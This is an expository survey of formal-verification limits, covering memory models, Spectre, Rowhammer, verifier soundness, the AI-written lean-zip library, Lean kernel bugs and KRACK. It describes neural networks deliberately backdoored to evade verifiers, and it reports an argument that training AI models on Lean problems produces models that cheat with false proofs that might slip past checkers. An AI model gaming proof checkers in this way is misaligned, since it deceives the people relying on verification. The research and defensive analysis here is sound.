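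Alglave and colleagues generated 8,117 litmus tests for IBM's Power architecture and 9,761 for Arm's. They ran the tests on three generations of Power machines and on nine Arm-based systems from NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Apple and Samsung.

The Power machines never produced a result that the new model forbade. An earlier model ruled out results that Power chips do produce, even though its developers had consulted an IBM designer and tested it extensively. In 1,182 tests, the new model allowed a result that no Power machine showed. This does not refute the model, because IBM may permit behaviour that only its later chips will exhibit. A program written on the assumption that this behaviour never occurs could fail on those chips.

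On the Arm systems, 1,500 tests gave results that the same model forbade, and the team had to decide whether the model or the chips were wrong. Some of the results came from a hardware bug that Arm acknowledged in its Cortex-A9 cores. When a thread read one location twice, the second read could return an older value than the first. In the simplest test for this bug, it appeared about 10 million times in 95 billion runs. Arm's designers called another kind of result desirable, so the team relaxed the model to allow it.

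With the acknowledged bug set aside, 31 tests still produced results that the revised model forbade. Alglave and colleagues believe these are further bugs, but they had not yet confirmed this with Arm, and they do not claim that their model is definitive. Their caution is reasonable, because if testers could dismiss every awkward result as a hardware bug, no test would count against the model. Testers need an independent reason to blame the chip, such as Arm's written acknowledgement of the bug in repeated reads.

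Some of the remaining results were extremely rare. One appeared 9 times in 17 billion runs, about once in 1.9 billion. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need about 5.7 billion runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

More recent work extends these methods to exceptions, which are events, such as memory faults, that make a processor interrupt a program. *Relaxed exception semantics for Arm-A (extended version)* (2024) reports that a new model matched the results of hardware tests and the researchers' understanding of Arm's intentions, excluding tests in which one core interrupts another. The researchers took the meaning of each instruction from Arm's official specification, translated into Sail, and found and fixed several bugs in it, including missing checks for whether a processor has a particular feature.

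### Spectre and leakage contracts

Litmus tests compare the final values in registers and memory. A chip can get all of these right and still leak a secret, as the Spectre attacks showed when researchers disclosed them in 2018. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, explain the problem with a program of three steps:

1. Load item x of the first array.
2. Check whether y is less than 10.
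3. If it is, load item y of the second array.

Let the first array start at address 100 and the second at address 200, and let x be 10 and y be 20. In the instruction-set model, the program loads address 110, then stops because y is too large. A real processor may predict the outcome of the check instead of waiting for it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor loads address 220 and then discards the value. The registers and memory still match the model, but the cache now holds a copy of the data at address 220. An attacker who can find out which part of the cache changed can learn that y was 20.

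A leakage contract makes a model's silence about such effects into an explicit assumption. It states what a chip may reveal when it runs a program. The contract trace is the list of observations that the contract permits, and the hardware trace is what an attacker actually measures on the chip. For a program P, two inputs D and D′, and an initial state C of the chip's caches and predictors, the requirement is:

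Contract(P, D) = Contract(P, D′) ⇒ Hardware(P, D, C) = Hardware(P, D′, C)

A chip complies with the contract if, for every program and initial state, an attacker observing the chip cannot tell apart any two inputs that look the same under the contract. The seL4 confidentiality theorem has a similar form, but the attacker's observations in it come from a model.

Suppose a contract reveals only the addresses that the program is meant to load. Its trace for the example is (110), whether y is 20 or 30. The hardware traces are (110, 220) and (110, 230), so the chip violates the contract. A weaker contract also reveals the addresses that the processor loads after a wrong guess. Its traces for the two inputs differ, so the example is no longer a violation. The weaker contract is easier for a chip to meet, but programmers have more work to do because they must keep secrets out of the addresses on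 both sides of every branch.

Oleksenko and colleagues built a tool, also called Revizor, that searches for violations. It generates short random programs and many inputs for each. A modified emulator computes the contract traces, including those for wrong guesses. Revizor then runs the programs on the chip. Before each run it fills part of the cache with its own data, and afterwards checks which entries the program displaced. If two inputs have the same contract trace but different hardware traces, it has found a violation. Because it compares hardware traces only with one another, the researchers don't need to know how the chip works inside.

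Revizor runs the inputs in sequence, so that each one trains the chip's predictors for the next. It starts with programs of eight instructions and makes them longer once it has covered the instruction combinations most likely to cause speculation.

The researchers tested two Intel processors, from the Skylake and Coffee Lake generations, against four contracts, stopping after 24 hours or at the first violation. Against the strictest contract, Revizor took about five minutes on average to find the kind of leak in the example and 73 minutes to find another kind of Spectre leak. It also found two known vulnerabilities of a different type, one of them on a processor whose hardware Intel had changed to prevent the other. It discovered new variants in which the time a division takes affects which data end up in the cache. Existing defences already prevented these variants.

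They also used Revizor to test whether a write leaves the cache unchanged until the processor has made the write final, as several proposed defences assume. They found no violation on Skylake but found one on Coffee Lake, the newer chip, so a defence that relies on this assumption could leak there.

Revizor can also miss violations. In one experiment it initially found no violation of a particular contract, but it found one in a later run, made while reviewers were evaluating the software. Revizor observed only one cache and used at most 719 distinct instructions, partly because the emulator handled some of the others incorrectly. Oleksenko and colleagues warn that testing with random programs may be too slow to find leaks that need a complicated combination of events.

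### Memory that changes and processors that miscalculate

A design error affects every chip made to that design, but physical faults can differ from one chip to the next. A Rowhammer attack, for example, flips a bit in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, and the number of accesses needed depends on the chip. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) reports tests on 1,580 memory chips from the three major manufacturers, with the built-in protection turned off. In the most vulnerable chip, 4,800 accesses to each of two rows, or 9,600 in total, were enough to flip a bit. The corresponding figure in 2014 was 139,000 accesses to a single row, according to *Fundamentally Understanding and Solving RowHammer* (2022). The total fell by a factor of about 14, and smaller memory cells are a major reason.

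An engineer could make a weaker assumption about memory than usual, namely that a cell keeps its value between writes as long as no neighbouring row is accessed more than 50,000 times before the next refresh. That assumption would have been consistent with the 2014 figure but badly wrong for chips tested in 2020.

The assumption that the protection works has also proved unsafe. Researchers flipped bits in DDR4 memory chips that manufacturers had advertised as free of Rowhammer. The industry added a feature to the next standard, DDR5, to help chips protect themselves. The later work that *DejaVu* (2026) cites includes Phoenix, an attack on DDR5, and GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of graphics processors.

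Processors can also make mistakes without any attacker. In a silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong result and reports no error. Engineers used to attribute most of these errors to radiation and other random disturbances. Facebook, now Meta, began investigating them in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that the company's engineers had identified hundreds of processors with the problem, and that some of the errors are repeatable and come from characteristics of the processor itself.

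Finding hundreds of faulty processors doesn't show how common the defect is, because a company with several million processors would find that many even if only one in 10,000 had it. The risk to the owner of a single machine might therefore be small, but the operator of a large data centre should expect to encounter the defect. Google and Alibaba have also reported silent errors, and *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) says that such errors still occur in processors and AI accelerators despite extensive validation.

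Software can catch some of these errors while it runs. Suppose a program multiplies the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the input (5, 6). The correct outputs are 17 and 39. The program can also add the rows to get (4, 6) and multiply that by the same input, which gives 56, the sum of the two outputs. If a faulty processor returns 38 instead of 39, the outputs add up to 55 and the program can raise an alarm. This check is a runtime monitor for the assumption that the processor calculates correctly, though it would miss two errors that cancel out. With fractions, even a processor that works correctly may produce slightly different totals, because it rounds its results.

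### The order of additions

Most computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits. The common single-precision format has 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. If a program adds 1 to 16,777,216, the processor rounds the result back to 16,777,216. The answer to a simple sum can therefore depend on the order:

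(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

The double-precision format has 53 binary digits and gives 1 both times, but the same thing happens in that format at 2⁵³.

A neural network computes many long sums. To save time, hardware and software libraries split each sum into parts, compute them in parallel and combine the results. The order of the additions can depend on the processor, the library and the number of inputs processed together, and on some systems it varies from run to run. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, even if a + b and b + a count as the same.

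A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in some region. A typical property is robustness, which means that a small change to an image does not change the network's answer. Let f(x) be the correct label's score minus another label's score. For an image x*, the verifier tries to prove that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x within a distance ε of x*. Researchers have applied such tools to networks such as those of ACAS Xu, a system for avoiding aircraft collisions.

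Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers treat f as a function of real numbers, while the deployed network computes something slightly different. They write the deployed network as r(x; E), where the environment E includes the hardware, the number format and the order of operations. A proof about f gives an abstract guarantee, and an operational guarantee would have to be about r.

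Many verifiers account for rounding by calculating a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. These bounds are certain to contain the exact result, but they may not contain the result the deployed system computes. For example, a verifier that adds 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 from left to right gets 2 and then 16,777,218. Both results are exact, so its lower and upper bounds are the same. A chip that starts with the large number loses each 1 to rounding and returns 16,777,216, which is outside the verifier's bounds.

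Running the verifier with perfect precision would not help, because it would still check f instead of the deployed network. The verifier has what Szász and colleagues call theoretical soundness (soundness for f) but lacks practical soundness (soundness for the deployed network).

### Testing verifiers with constructed networks

Earlier researchers had attacked verified networks through numerical errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, by Jia and Rinard, describes one such attack. According to Szász and colleagues, it works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions. Zombori and others exploited numerical errors inside the verifier itself, which is a fault in the trusted computing base and could in principle be repaired there. Szász and colleagues wanted to show that a verifier without such faults could still miss what a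 deployed network does.

The researchers started with a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, which others had trained to resist small changes to its input. They built five altered versions, each with a hidden component that reacted to the computing environment, regardless of the image, and made the network misclassify almost everything. In two versions the component reacted to the numerical precision, and in three to the order of additions. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when the component was inactive and 0.11% when it was active.

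To see whether the three order-sensitive networks would misbehave in practice, the researchers ran them in eight environments, combining two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two types of processor (ordinary and graphics), and two batch sizes (one and ten images). Batch size is a routine setting that most users would consider harmless, but one network running under PyTorch on a graphics processor misbehaved when it received one image at a time and worked normally when it received ten.

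They then tried eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) on the first 100 test images. They ran β-CROWN in three configurations, for ten setups in total. A setup passed if it did not certify any of the images as robust.

| Constructed network | Environments in which it misbehaved | Setups that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to precision | The precision it was built for | 0 of 10 |
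| Reacts to order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Reacts to order, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Reacts to order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

All the verifiers missed the hidden behaviour in the first and last networks. Only DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono passed on the harder network. Szász and colleagues attribute these passes to luck, since the four tools may calculate wider bounds or happen to add the numbers in a different order. They prove that the methods behind the verifiers cannot guarantee practical soundness in every environment.

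The last row is the easiest to dispute. That network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments, so certifying it would be correct for all eight. Szász and colleagues reply that engineers can seldom list every order a complex system might use, so a sound verifier should cover them all. This is reasonable if nobody controls the deployment, but if a device's manufacturer fixes its chip, library and settings, the verifier needs to cover only that combination.

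The experiment also doesn't show how often ordinary networks are affected. Szász and colleagues designed their networks to exploit the gap, and a real attacker would need some knowledge of the target system and a chance to alter the network. They cite work by Shanmugavelu and others in which changing the order of operations was enough to create inputs that a network misclassifies. The results are a good reason not to rely on a verifier's certificate alone when a network comes from an untrusted supplier.

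### Possible remedies

Szász and colleagues suggest what a practically sound verifier would need, but they do not offer one. The most direct approach is to keep the computing environment constant. If the deployed system always adds numbers in the same known order, with known precision and rounding, a verifier that follows the same steps will calculate bounds that contain the system's actual output. For the sum 1 + 1 + 16,777,216, it would start with the large number, as the chip does, and its lower bound would be no higher than the chip's answer. The verifier would have to reproduce every relevant detail, and a library update or a different batch size could invalidate the proof. Engineers could check for such changes by running a fixed set of inputs and comparing the outputs bit by bit, although matching outputs would not establish the order of every sum.

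They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which numbers have a set number of digits after the point and developers can limit the rounding error. Using it would require changing the deployed network as well as the verifier.

If the order of additions is unknown, a verifier could search for the order that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that this is computationally intractable in general, because other researchers have proved that a very similar problem is. Simple rules, such as always adding the largest numbers first, do not reliably find the lowest result.

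A verifier could avoid the search by allowing for the worst rounding error in any order. If it has to add n numbers, and each addition can introduce a relative error of at most u, the total error is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (sum of the numbers' sizes)

In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴. For 1 + 1 + 16,777,216, the formula allows an error of about 2, and the chip's answer was off by exactly 2. A verifier that widened its bounds by this amount would have included the chip's answer without knowing the order of the additions. The allowance grows with the length of the sums and has to be carried through every layer, so the verifier would probably fail to certify some networks that are robust. Its guarantee would also still depend on the chip rounding each addition in the standard way and at a known precision.

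## lean-zip: a program proved correct and then fuzzed

In early 2026, AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip and proved its main property in less than two weeks. The seL4 proof, by comparison, took 11 person-years. The agents wrote both the program and the proof in Lean, which is a programming language and a proof assistant. In April, another AI agent attacked lean-zip with standard testing tools and found faults only in code that the proofs did not cover. From July to September, researchers using AI models found several ways to make Lean itself accept false theorems.

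### How AI agents wrote the program and its proof

Many systems compress data with zlib, a C library. Its core algorithm, DEFLATE, replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones and gives common symbols shorter codes. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organization that develops Lean, had Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude convert zlib to Lean. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), a blog post by Lean's creator, describes the work. Claude wrote a readable version of the program, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. Claude also started on a faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the first.

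CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 Claude sessions and 653 accepted changes between 19 February and 22 April. De Moura announced the main theorem on 28 February, so Claude must have proved it in the first ten days. In mathematical notation, the theorem is

decompress(compress(x, level)) = x

for every input x smaller than 1 GB and every compression level. In words, anyone who compresses data with lean-zip and then decompresses the result gets the original back.

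The 1 GB limit comes from the proof, not the zlib format. De Moura explains that Claude's proof used "fuel", a counter that caps the number of steps a program may take, and that Claude chose a cap large enough to complete the proof. By June, the version of the theorem on Lean's home page (2026) had no fixed limit. The caller sets a maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any input that fits within it. This maximum is useful anyway, because an attacker can make a small file that expands to an enormous size.

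### Two functions that only copy

The theorem that decompress(compress(x)) = x for every x also holds for a program that compresses nothing, such as one in which both functions return their input unchanged.

A theorem that the output is always shorter than the input would exclude this, but it cannot be true. There are 256ⁿ inputs of n bytes and only (256ⁿ − 1)/255 shorter outputs, so some inputs would have to share an output, and no decompressor could tell them apart. A better approach is to define the DEFLATE format formally and prove that compress always produces a valid DEFLATE file.

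lean-zip's round-trip theorems for raw DEFLATE data and for the gzip format do not exclude copying, since two copying functions satisfy them as well. The project also has proofs about its variable-length codes and its checksums. But facts about these components don't determine what the whole program writes, unless a further theorem connects them to its output.

The best published evidence that the Lean version does more than copy its input is that it passed zlib's existing test suite. A function that only copied would fail any test that gave it a file compressed by another program. De Moura takes the result as confirmation that the two libraries behave equivalently, but a finite set of tests can't establish that.

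The README for kim-em's *lean-zip* describes functions that call the original C library, so a tester could also compress files with the Lean version and decompress them with the C library, or the reverse. This test would catch a compressor that only copies its input. It would also catch a subtler failure, in which the compressor and decompressor share a private format that no other program can read.

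The round-trip theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed. Most files a decompressor receives come from other programs, and some come from attackers.

### Nineteen hours of fuzzing

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment that tested lean-zip with hostile files. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The author also removed the links to the C library, then gave Claude a server and left it to look for faults.

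Claude used the fuzzing tool AFL++ with AddressSanitizer, Valgrind and UBSan, which detect invalid memory access and other undefined behaviour in a running program. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including the decompressors, the compressor and the code that unpacks archives. The fuzzers executed the program 105.8 million times.

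The fuzzers found four inputs that crashed the program, and Claude identified two faults. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory and read files. The other was a denial-of-service vulnerability in lean-zip's archive parser. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code.

A fuzzer derives new inputs from earlier ones and favours unusual cases, which helps it find faults but makes it less suitable for estimating how often they occur. The 3/p rule would put the rate of memory errors in the verified code below about one in 35 million if the inputs had been independent samples of real use, which they were not.

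The result also has little bearing on the main theorem, because the error-detecting tools would not detect a decompressor that silently returned the wrong bytes, and the theorem doesn't cover memory errors. Those errors were absent largely because the rules of the Lean language prevent many of the mistakes that C allows. Claude, which had not been told about the proofs, assessed the code and reached the same conclusion.

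A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file it contains, and lean-zip's archive parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the archive. An archive of 156 bytes could list a file of several exabytes, which would make lean-zip run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the figure first. The post initially describes all the code under test as verified, but it later explains that no theorems were ever proved about the archive parser.

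### How 24 + n becomes 23

When a Lean program needs an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, using the first 24 for its own records. A 64-bit processor stores sizes as whole numbers up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and a larger result wraps round to zero and starts again. If the program asks for the largest possible array, the sum is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps to 23

The runtime therefore gets a block of about 23 bytes, but then reads up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from a file into the array. The array's contents should begin after the 24 bytes of records, so even the first byte from the file lands outside the block and may overwrite something else. An attacker can cause this with another 156-byte archive whose size field holds the largest possible number.

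Only the 24 largest values of n make the sum wrap. A tester who picked 64-bit sizes at random would hit one of them about once in 770 million billion attempts, so testers have to try extreme values deliberately. With a slightly smaller size, the sum does not wrap and the program runs out of memory instead, as in the denial of service. If the archive parser had checked the size field, neither archive would have worked.

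The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Lean's release notes (2026) date the fix to 14 April. The runtime now checks such sums when it allocates memory, and if one overflows, the program gets an out-of-memory error instead of a block that is too small.

### Whether the proof failed

The obvious objection to the post's title is that the proof never failed. Both faults were outside the code that the theorems cover, as the post acknowledges. The overflow also occurs only at sizes close to 2⁶⁴, far above the theorem's 1 GB limit. After Lean's developers repaired the runtime, the proof needed no changes.

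This is a good defence of the theorem, but someone who opens a malicious archive runs the whole program. In the terms of Li and colleagues, the abstract guarantee was true, but one of the assumptions behind the operational guarantee was false. De Moura's announcement describes a proof checker of a few thousand lines as the only part that people must trust. That is accurate for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but someone who runs lean-zip also has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, and the C compiler that translates the code Lean generates.

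Earlier studies of verified software found a similar pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, found using Csmith, a generator of random C programs. According to the fuzzing post, Csmith found no bugs in the verified optimization passes of the CompCert compiler but found some in its unverified front end, the part that reads the C code. CompCert's developers later extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

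Two other CompCert bugs came from the model of the processor. Some PowerPC instructions have only 16 bits for a memory offset, and the model left out this limit, so CompCert could generate an instruction with an offset that did not fit. The assembler, which turns such instructions into machine code, rejected the output.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three projects that had proved the correctness of software running across several machines. Through testing and code review they found 16 bugs:

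| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

No errors were found in the protocols that the three projects had verified. The bugs in the connecting code resemble the overflow in Lean's runtime. Bugs in verification tools were the rarest, but they can be the most damaging, because a faulty tool may approve a program that does not meet its specification.

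### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean's kernel is the small program that checks every step of a proof. If it accepts a single contradiction, such as 0 = 1, an attacker can use it to prove any statement, including that a faulty program is correct. Lean's record used to be very good. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel, the previous version, in its entire release history. *Lean4Lean* describes a second checker, written in Lean so that its developers can prove it correct. That 2024 work exposed one soundness bug.

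In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Lean accepted Kumar's disproof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the underlying bug. The developers had a fix within an hour, according to de Moura's account, which is quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

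The flaw was in how the kernel checked new data types. A type can have a parameter, as "list of numbers" has the parameter "numbers". A new type can also contain itself inside another type, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel simplified such definitions before checking them. If none of the data used a parameter, the simplification removed it, and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could hide an expression there that treated a value of one type as if it belonged to another, and use it to prove a contradiction.

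Ordinary Lean source code cannot exploit this, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the parameter. An attacker needs a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean and can pass a definition directly to the kernel. But a user can run somebody else's metaprogram just by building a project that depends on it. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) announced a demonstration that proved 0 = 1 under Lean's strictest setting. Lean reported that the proof used no axioms, and Lean's own tool for rechecking finished proofs accepted it.

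Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda checked the parameter that the kernel ignored, but because of an unrelated bug, it did not verify the type name in an expression that takes one component out of a larger value. Kumar's disproof had an expression of this kind in that parameter. The nanoda bug had only recently become public, and its fix was a week old when Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

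Brossard concludes that independent rechecking was not sufficient against this flaw. Because the attack needed a different bug in each of two programs, de Moura thinks independent checking still works as long as people keep both up to date. Both views fit the facts, but updating protects users only from bugs that somebody has already found.

### Further faults in August and September

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe the fixes.

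One fault involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions, which is harmless by itself. But the kernel stored positive results and chained them together, so testing whether a equals c could give a negative result at first and a positive one after the kernel had found that a equals b and b equals c. An attacker could use the changing result to build a definition whose parts contradicted each other.

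Another fault was in how the kernel distinguished propositions from data. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as interchangeable, so it must not be possible to extract different data from two of them. When the kernel couldn't determine whether something was a proposition, it treated it as though it weren't one instead of rejecting the expression. This let an attacker extract data where the rules forbid it and derive a contradiction.

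The remaining fault was in the runtime. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to an object so that it can free the object's memory when none remain. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the count wrap round, much as 24 + n did. Lean would then free memory that was still in use, and the attacker could use the resulting corruption to produce a false proof. The official kernel depends on the same runtime as lean-zip, so a runtime bug can undermine the proof as well as the program. This weakens the objection that the April overflow was only a runtime matter, although the fuzzing experiment did not produce a false proof.

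In September, the security company Trail of Bits described a different kind of bug, one that did not involve the kernel, in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The bug was in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. According to its logical definition, the function should return an empty text when asked for one byte at an enormously distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean can accept the result of running compiled code as part of a proof, so Trail of Bits could combine the two answers to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

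A careful reader could have caught this false proof, because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Here the list included an extra axiom, which showed that the proof relied on the compiler. The same check would not have exposed Brossard's proof of 0 = 1. Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026 list a fix for the mismatch and additional checks in the kernel.

### What independent checkers add

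Lean's release notes and de Moura's account report how the faults in the official kernel affected nanoda:

| Fault in the official kernel or runtime | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter | Not affected, but an older version accepted the published proof because of its own bug |
| Chained equalities | It rejected both known exploits |
| Propositions mistaken for data | It accepted the false proof |
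| Wrapped reference count | Not affected |

An independent checker is most useful when it shares neither code nor design with the official one. The developers of the *Lean4Lean* checker copied its treatment of data types from the official kernel, so it had the unchecked-parameter bug too. Kernels affected by the equality fault produced a faulty rule for using a new data type, and produced it again when they rechecked the exported proof. Checkers that derive the rule in their own way rejected it, according to *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a test case on Lean's site for comparing kernels.

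Programs written by different people can still share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs. For example, nanoda is a separate program in another language, but it still accepted the false proof about propositions.

Attackers make the problem harder because they choose their proofs deliberately. Someone who knows a bug in each checker may be able to combine those bugs in one proof, as Kumar's disproof did.

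Two specialists, Max and Thomas, disagree about how much protection this leaves. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, they bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. The proof must also pass Comparator, which checks untrusted proofs in isolation and compares what they prove with a trusted statement. Comparator failed to catch the July kernel bug too.

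Max expects such a proof to appear because AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean problems, and he argues that such training regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, also expects more soundness bugs, but he thinks experts would notice an exploit quickly because they can inspect a proof in many ways. In the Collatz case, for example, Lean reports an error when someone writes out the malicious definition as ordinary source code. Thomas is less confident that experts would catch an exploit hidden in a very large proof, since AI models can produce far more code than people can read.

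Lean's developers and others are working on better defences. One project translates complicated data types into simpler ones that are easier to check, and it catches both exploits of the equality fault. Mario Carneiro and others are trying to prove the *Lean4Lean* checker correct, but its handling of complicated data types is among the parts they haven't finished.

None of these reports suggests that lean-zip's proof exploited a bug. The three faults Selsam reported require deliberately constructed input, which Claude had no evident reason to produce. Still, an AI agent wrote the proof with little human guidance, so it would be sensible to recheck it with the repaired kernel and a current version of nanoda. Rechecking would not have revealed the missing size check in the archive parser, because no theorem covered the parser.

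## Whether a specification says what was meant: WPA2, Cedar and AI-written specifications

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so even a faultless proof checker cannot detect that the specification is wrong. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting function's output must be in order. A function that discards its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The proofs behind WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, had a similar gap, which went unnoticed for 12 years.

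### Testing a specification with wrong programs

The programmer could add that the output must be as long as the input, but a function that returns only zeros would still pass. She can test each repair to the specification on deliberately wrong programs. For the input (3, 1, 3), the correct output is (1, 3, 3). The table shows which versions of the specification accept this output and which accept each of four wrong ones.

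| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same values | In order, each value as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| (0, 0, 0) | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| (1, 3) | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| (1, 1, 3) | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| (1, 3, 3) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Requiring both the same length and the same values would still let (1, 1, 3) through. The version in the last column has a condition for every value v:

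count(v, output) = count(v, input)

Here count(v, L) is the number of times v occurs in the list L. For plain numbers, exactly one output now satisfies the specification.

Testers usually make wrong programs by changing a correct one slightly, for instance by replacing "less than" with "at most". They call the results mutants and the method mutation testing. A specification that accepts a mutant may be too weak, but somebody has to look at the mutant to find out. In many sorting programs, changing "less than" to "at most" only makes the program swap equal items, which makes no visible difference with plain numbers. But if the program sorts employees by age, it may reverse two people of the same age who were in alphabetical order before. The specification allows this, and only the user knows whether it matters.

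A specification can also be too strong. If it requires each item to be larger than the one before, no program can satisfy it for (3, 1, 3), and the programmer will notice when her proof fails. She is less likely to notice if a precondition, which the input must meet for the guarantee to apply, is too strong. If she requires that no value occur twice in the input, the proof succeeds but doesn't cover (3, 1, 3). If no list can meet the precondition, every program satisfies the specification.

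### What researchers had proved about WPA2

*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker within radio range could break WPA2's encryption. The attack, called KRACK, exploits the four-way handshake, in which a client such as a phone and an access point such as a router agree on a fresh key. Both start with a shared secret, usually derived from the Wi-Fi password.

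1. The access point sends the client a random number.
2. The client picks its own random number, computes the key from the two numbers and the shared secret, and sends its number back.
3. The access point computes the same key and sends a message that makes the client install it, which means start using it for encryption.
4. The client confirms, and the access point installs the key too.

The client then encrypts each message with the key and a counter, which starts at zero and goes up by one every time. The key and the counter together produce a string of bits called the keystream. To encrypt a message m, the client computes m ⊕ k, where k is the keystream and ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. If it ever uses the same key and counter for a second message m′, the keystream cancels out:

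(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′

An attacker who knows one message can then read the other. If the first message m is 0110 and k is 1101, the client sends 1011. An attacker who knows m computes 1011 ⊕ 0110 and gets k. If the client encrypts its next message with the same k and sends 1110, the attacker decrypts it to 0011.

KRACK makes the client reuse counter values. The attacker blocks the client's confirmation, so the access point sends its last message again. The client then installs the same key a second time and resets its counter to zero. Radio noise can cause the same reset without an attacker.

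In 2005, He, Sundararajan and three colleagues had proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with or replays messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as no counter value repeats under the same key. KRACK contradicts neither result. The attacker never learns the key and cannot impersonate either side in the handshake, but the encryption also needs a counter that never repeats, which the handshake proof did not guarantee. The 2005 model did not define when a client installs the key, so nobody could have used it to check what happens if a client installs it twice.

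In his post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green concludes that people had examined the handshake and the encryption separately but apparently never the connection between them. He thinks this is because the number of cases grows too fast for people to follow. A commenter disagreed and thought the two proofs would have been easy to join. Vanhoef found the flaw by reading code. He was checking a claim for another paper, rereading part of the OpenBSD operating system that he had already read many times, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice.

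### A model that can reproduce the attack

Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017, and the IEEE, which maintains the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different one. Only informal arguments supported these countermeasures. A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both their own and the IEEE's, and proposed new ones.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built a model detailed enough to test the fixes. They identify three simplifications in the 2005 work, each of which would have been enough to hide KRACK:

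- It did not include the properties of the encryption.
- It left out all the counters except the one for the group key, which protects broadcast messages, and it stated that this counter only ever increases.
- It treated the handshake as a fixed sequence of steps, so no step could happen twice.

The 2005 proof's conclusions about the secrecy of the main key survived KRACK. But the analysis did contain a statement that was false of real devices, because devices that follow the standard can reset the group-key counter.

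In the new model, seven components can each move back to an earlier state, as real devices do. Cremers and colleagues also added a rule that an attacker who sees two different messages encrypted with the same key and counter learns the key. This overstates what a real attacker gains from one repetition, but it is safe because a system that withstands the stronger attacker also withstands the weaker one.

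Without the countermeasures, the model showed the KRACK attacks, which the 2005 model would not have done. This check is mutation testing applied to a whole protocol, using a version known to be broken instead of an incorrect sorting program.

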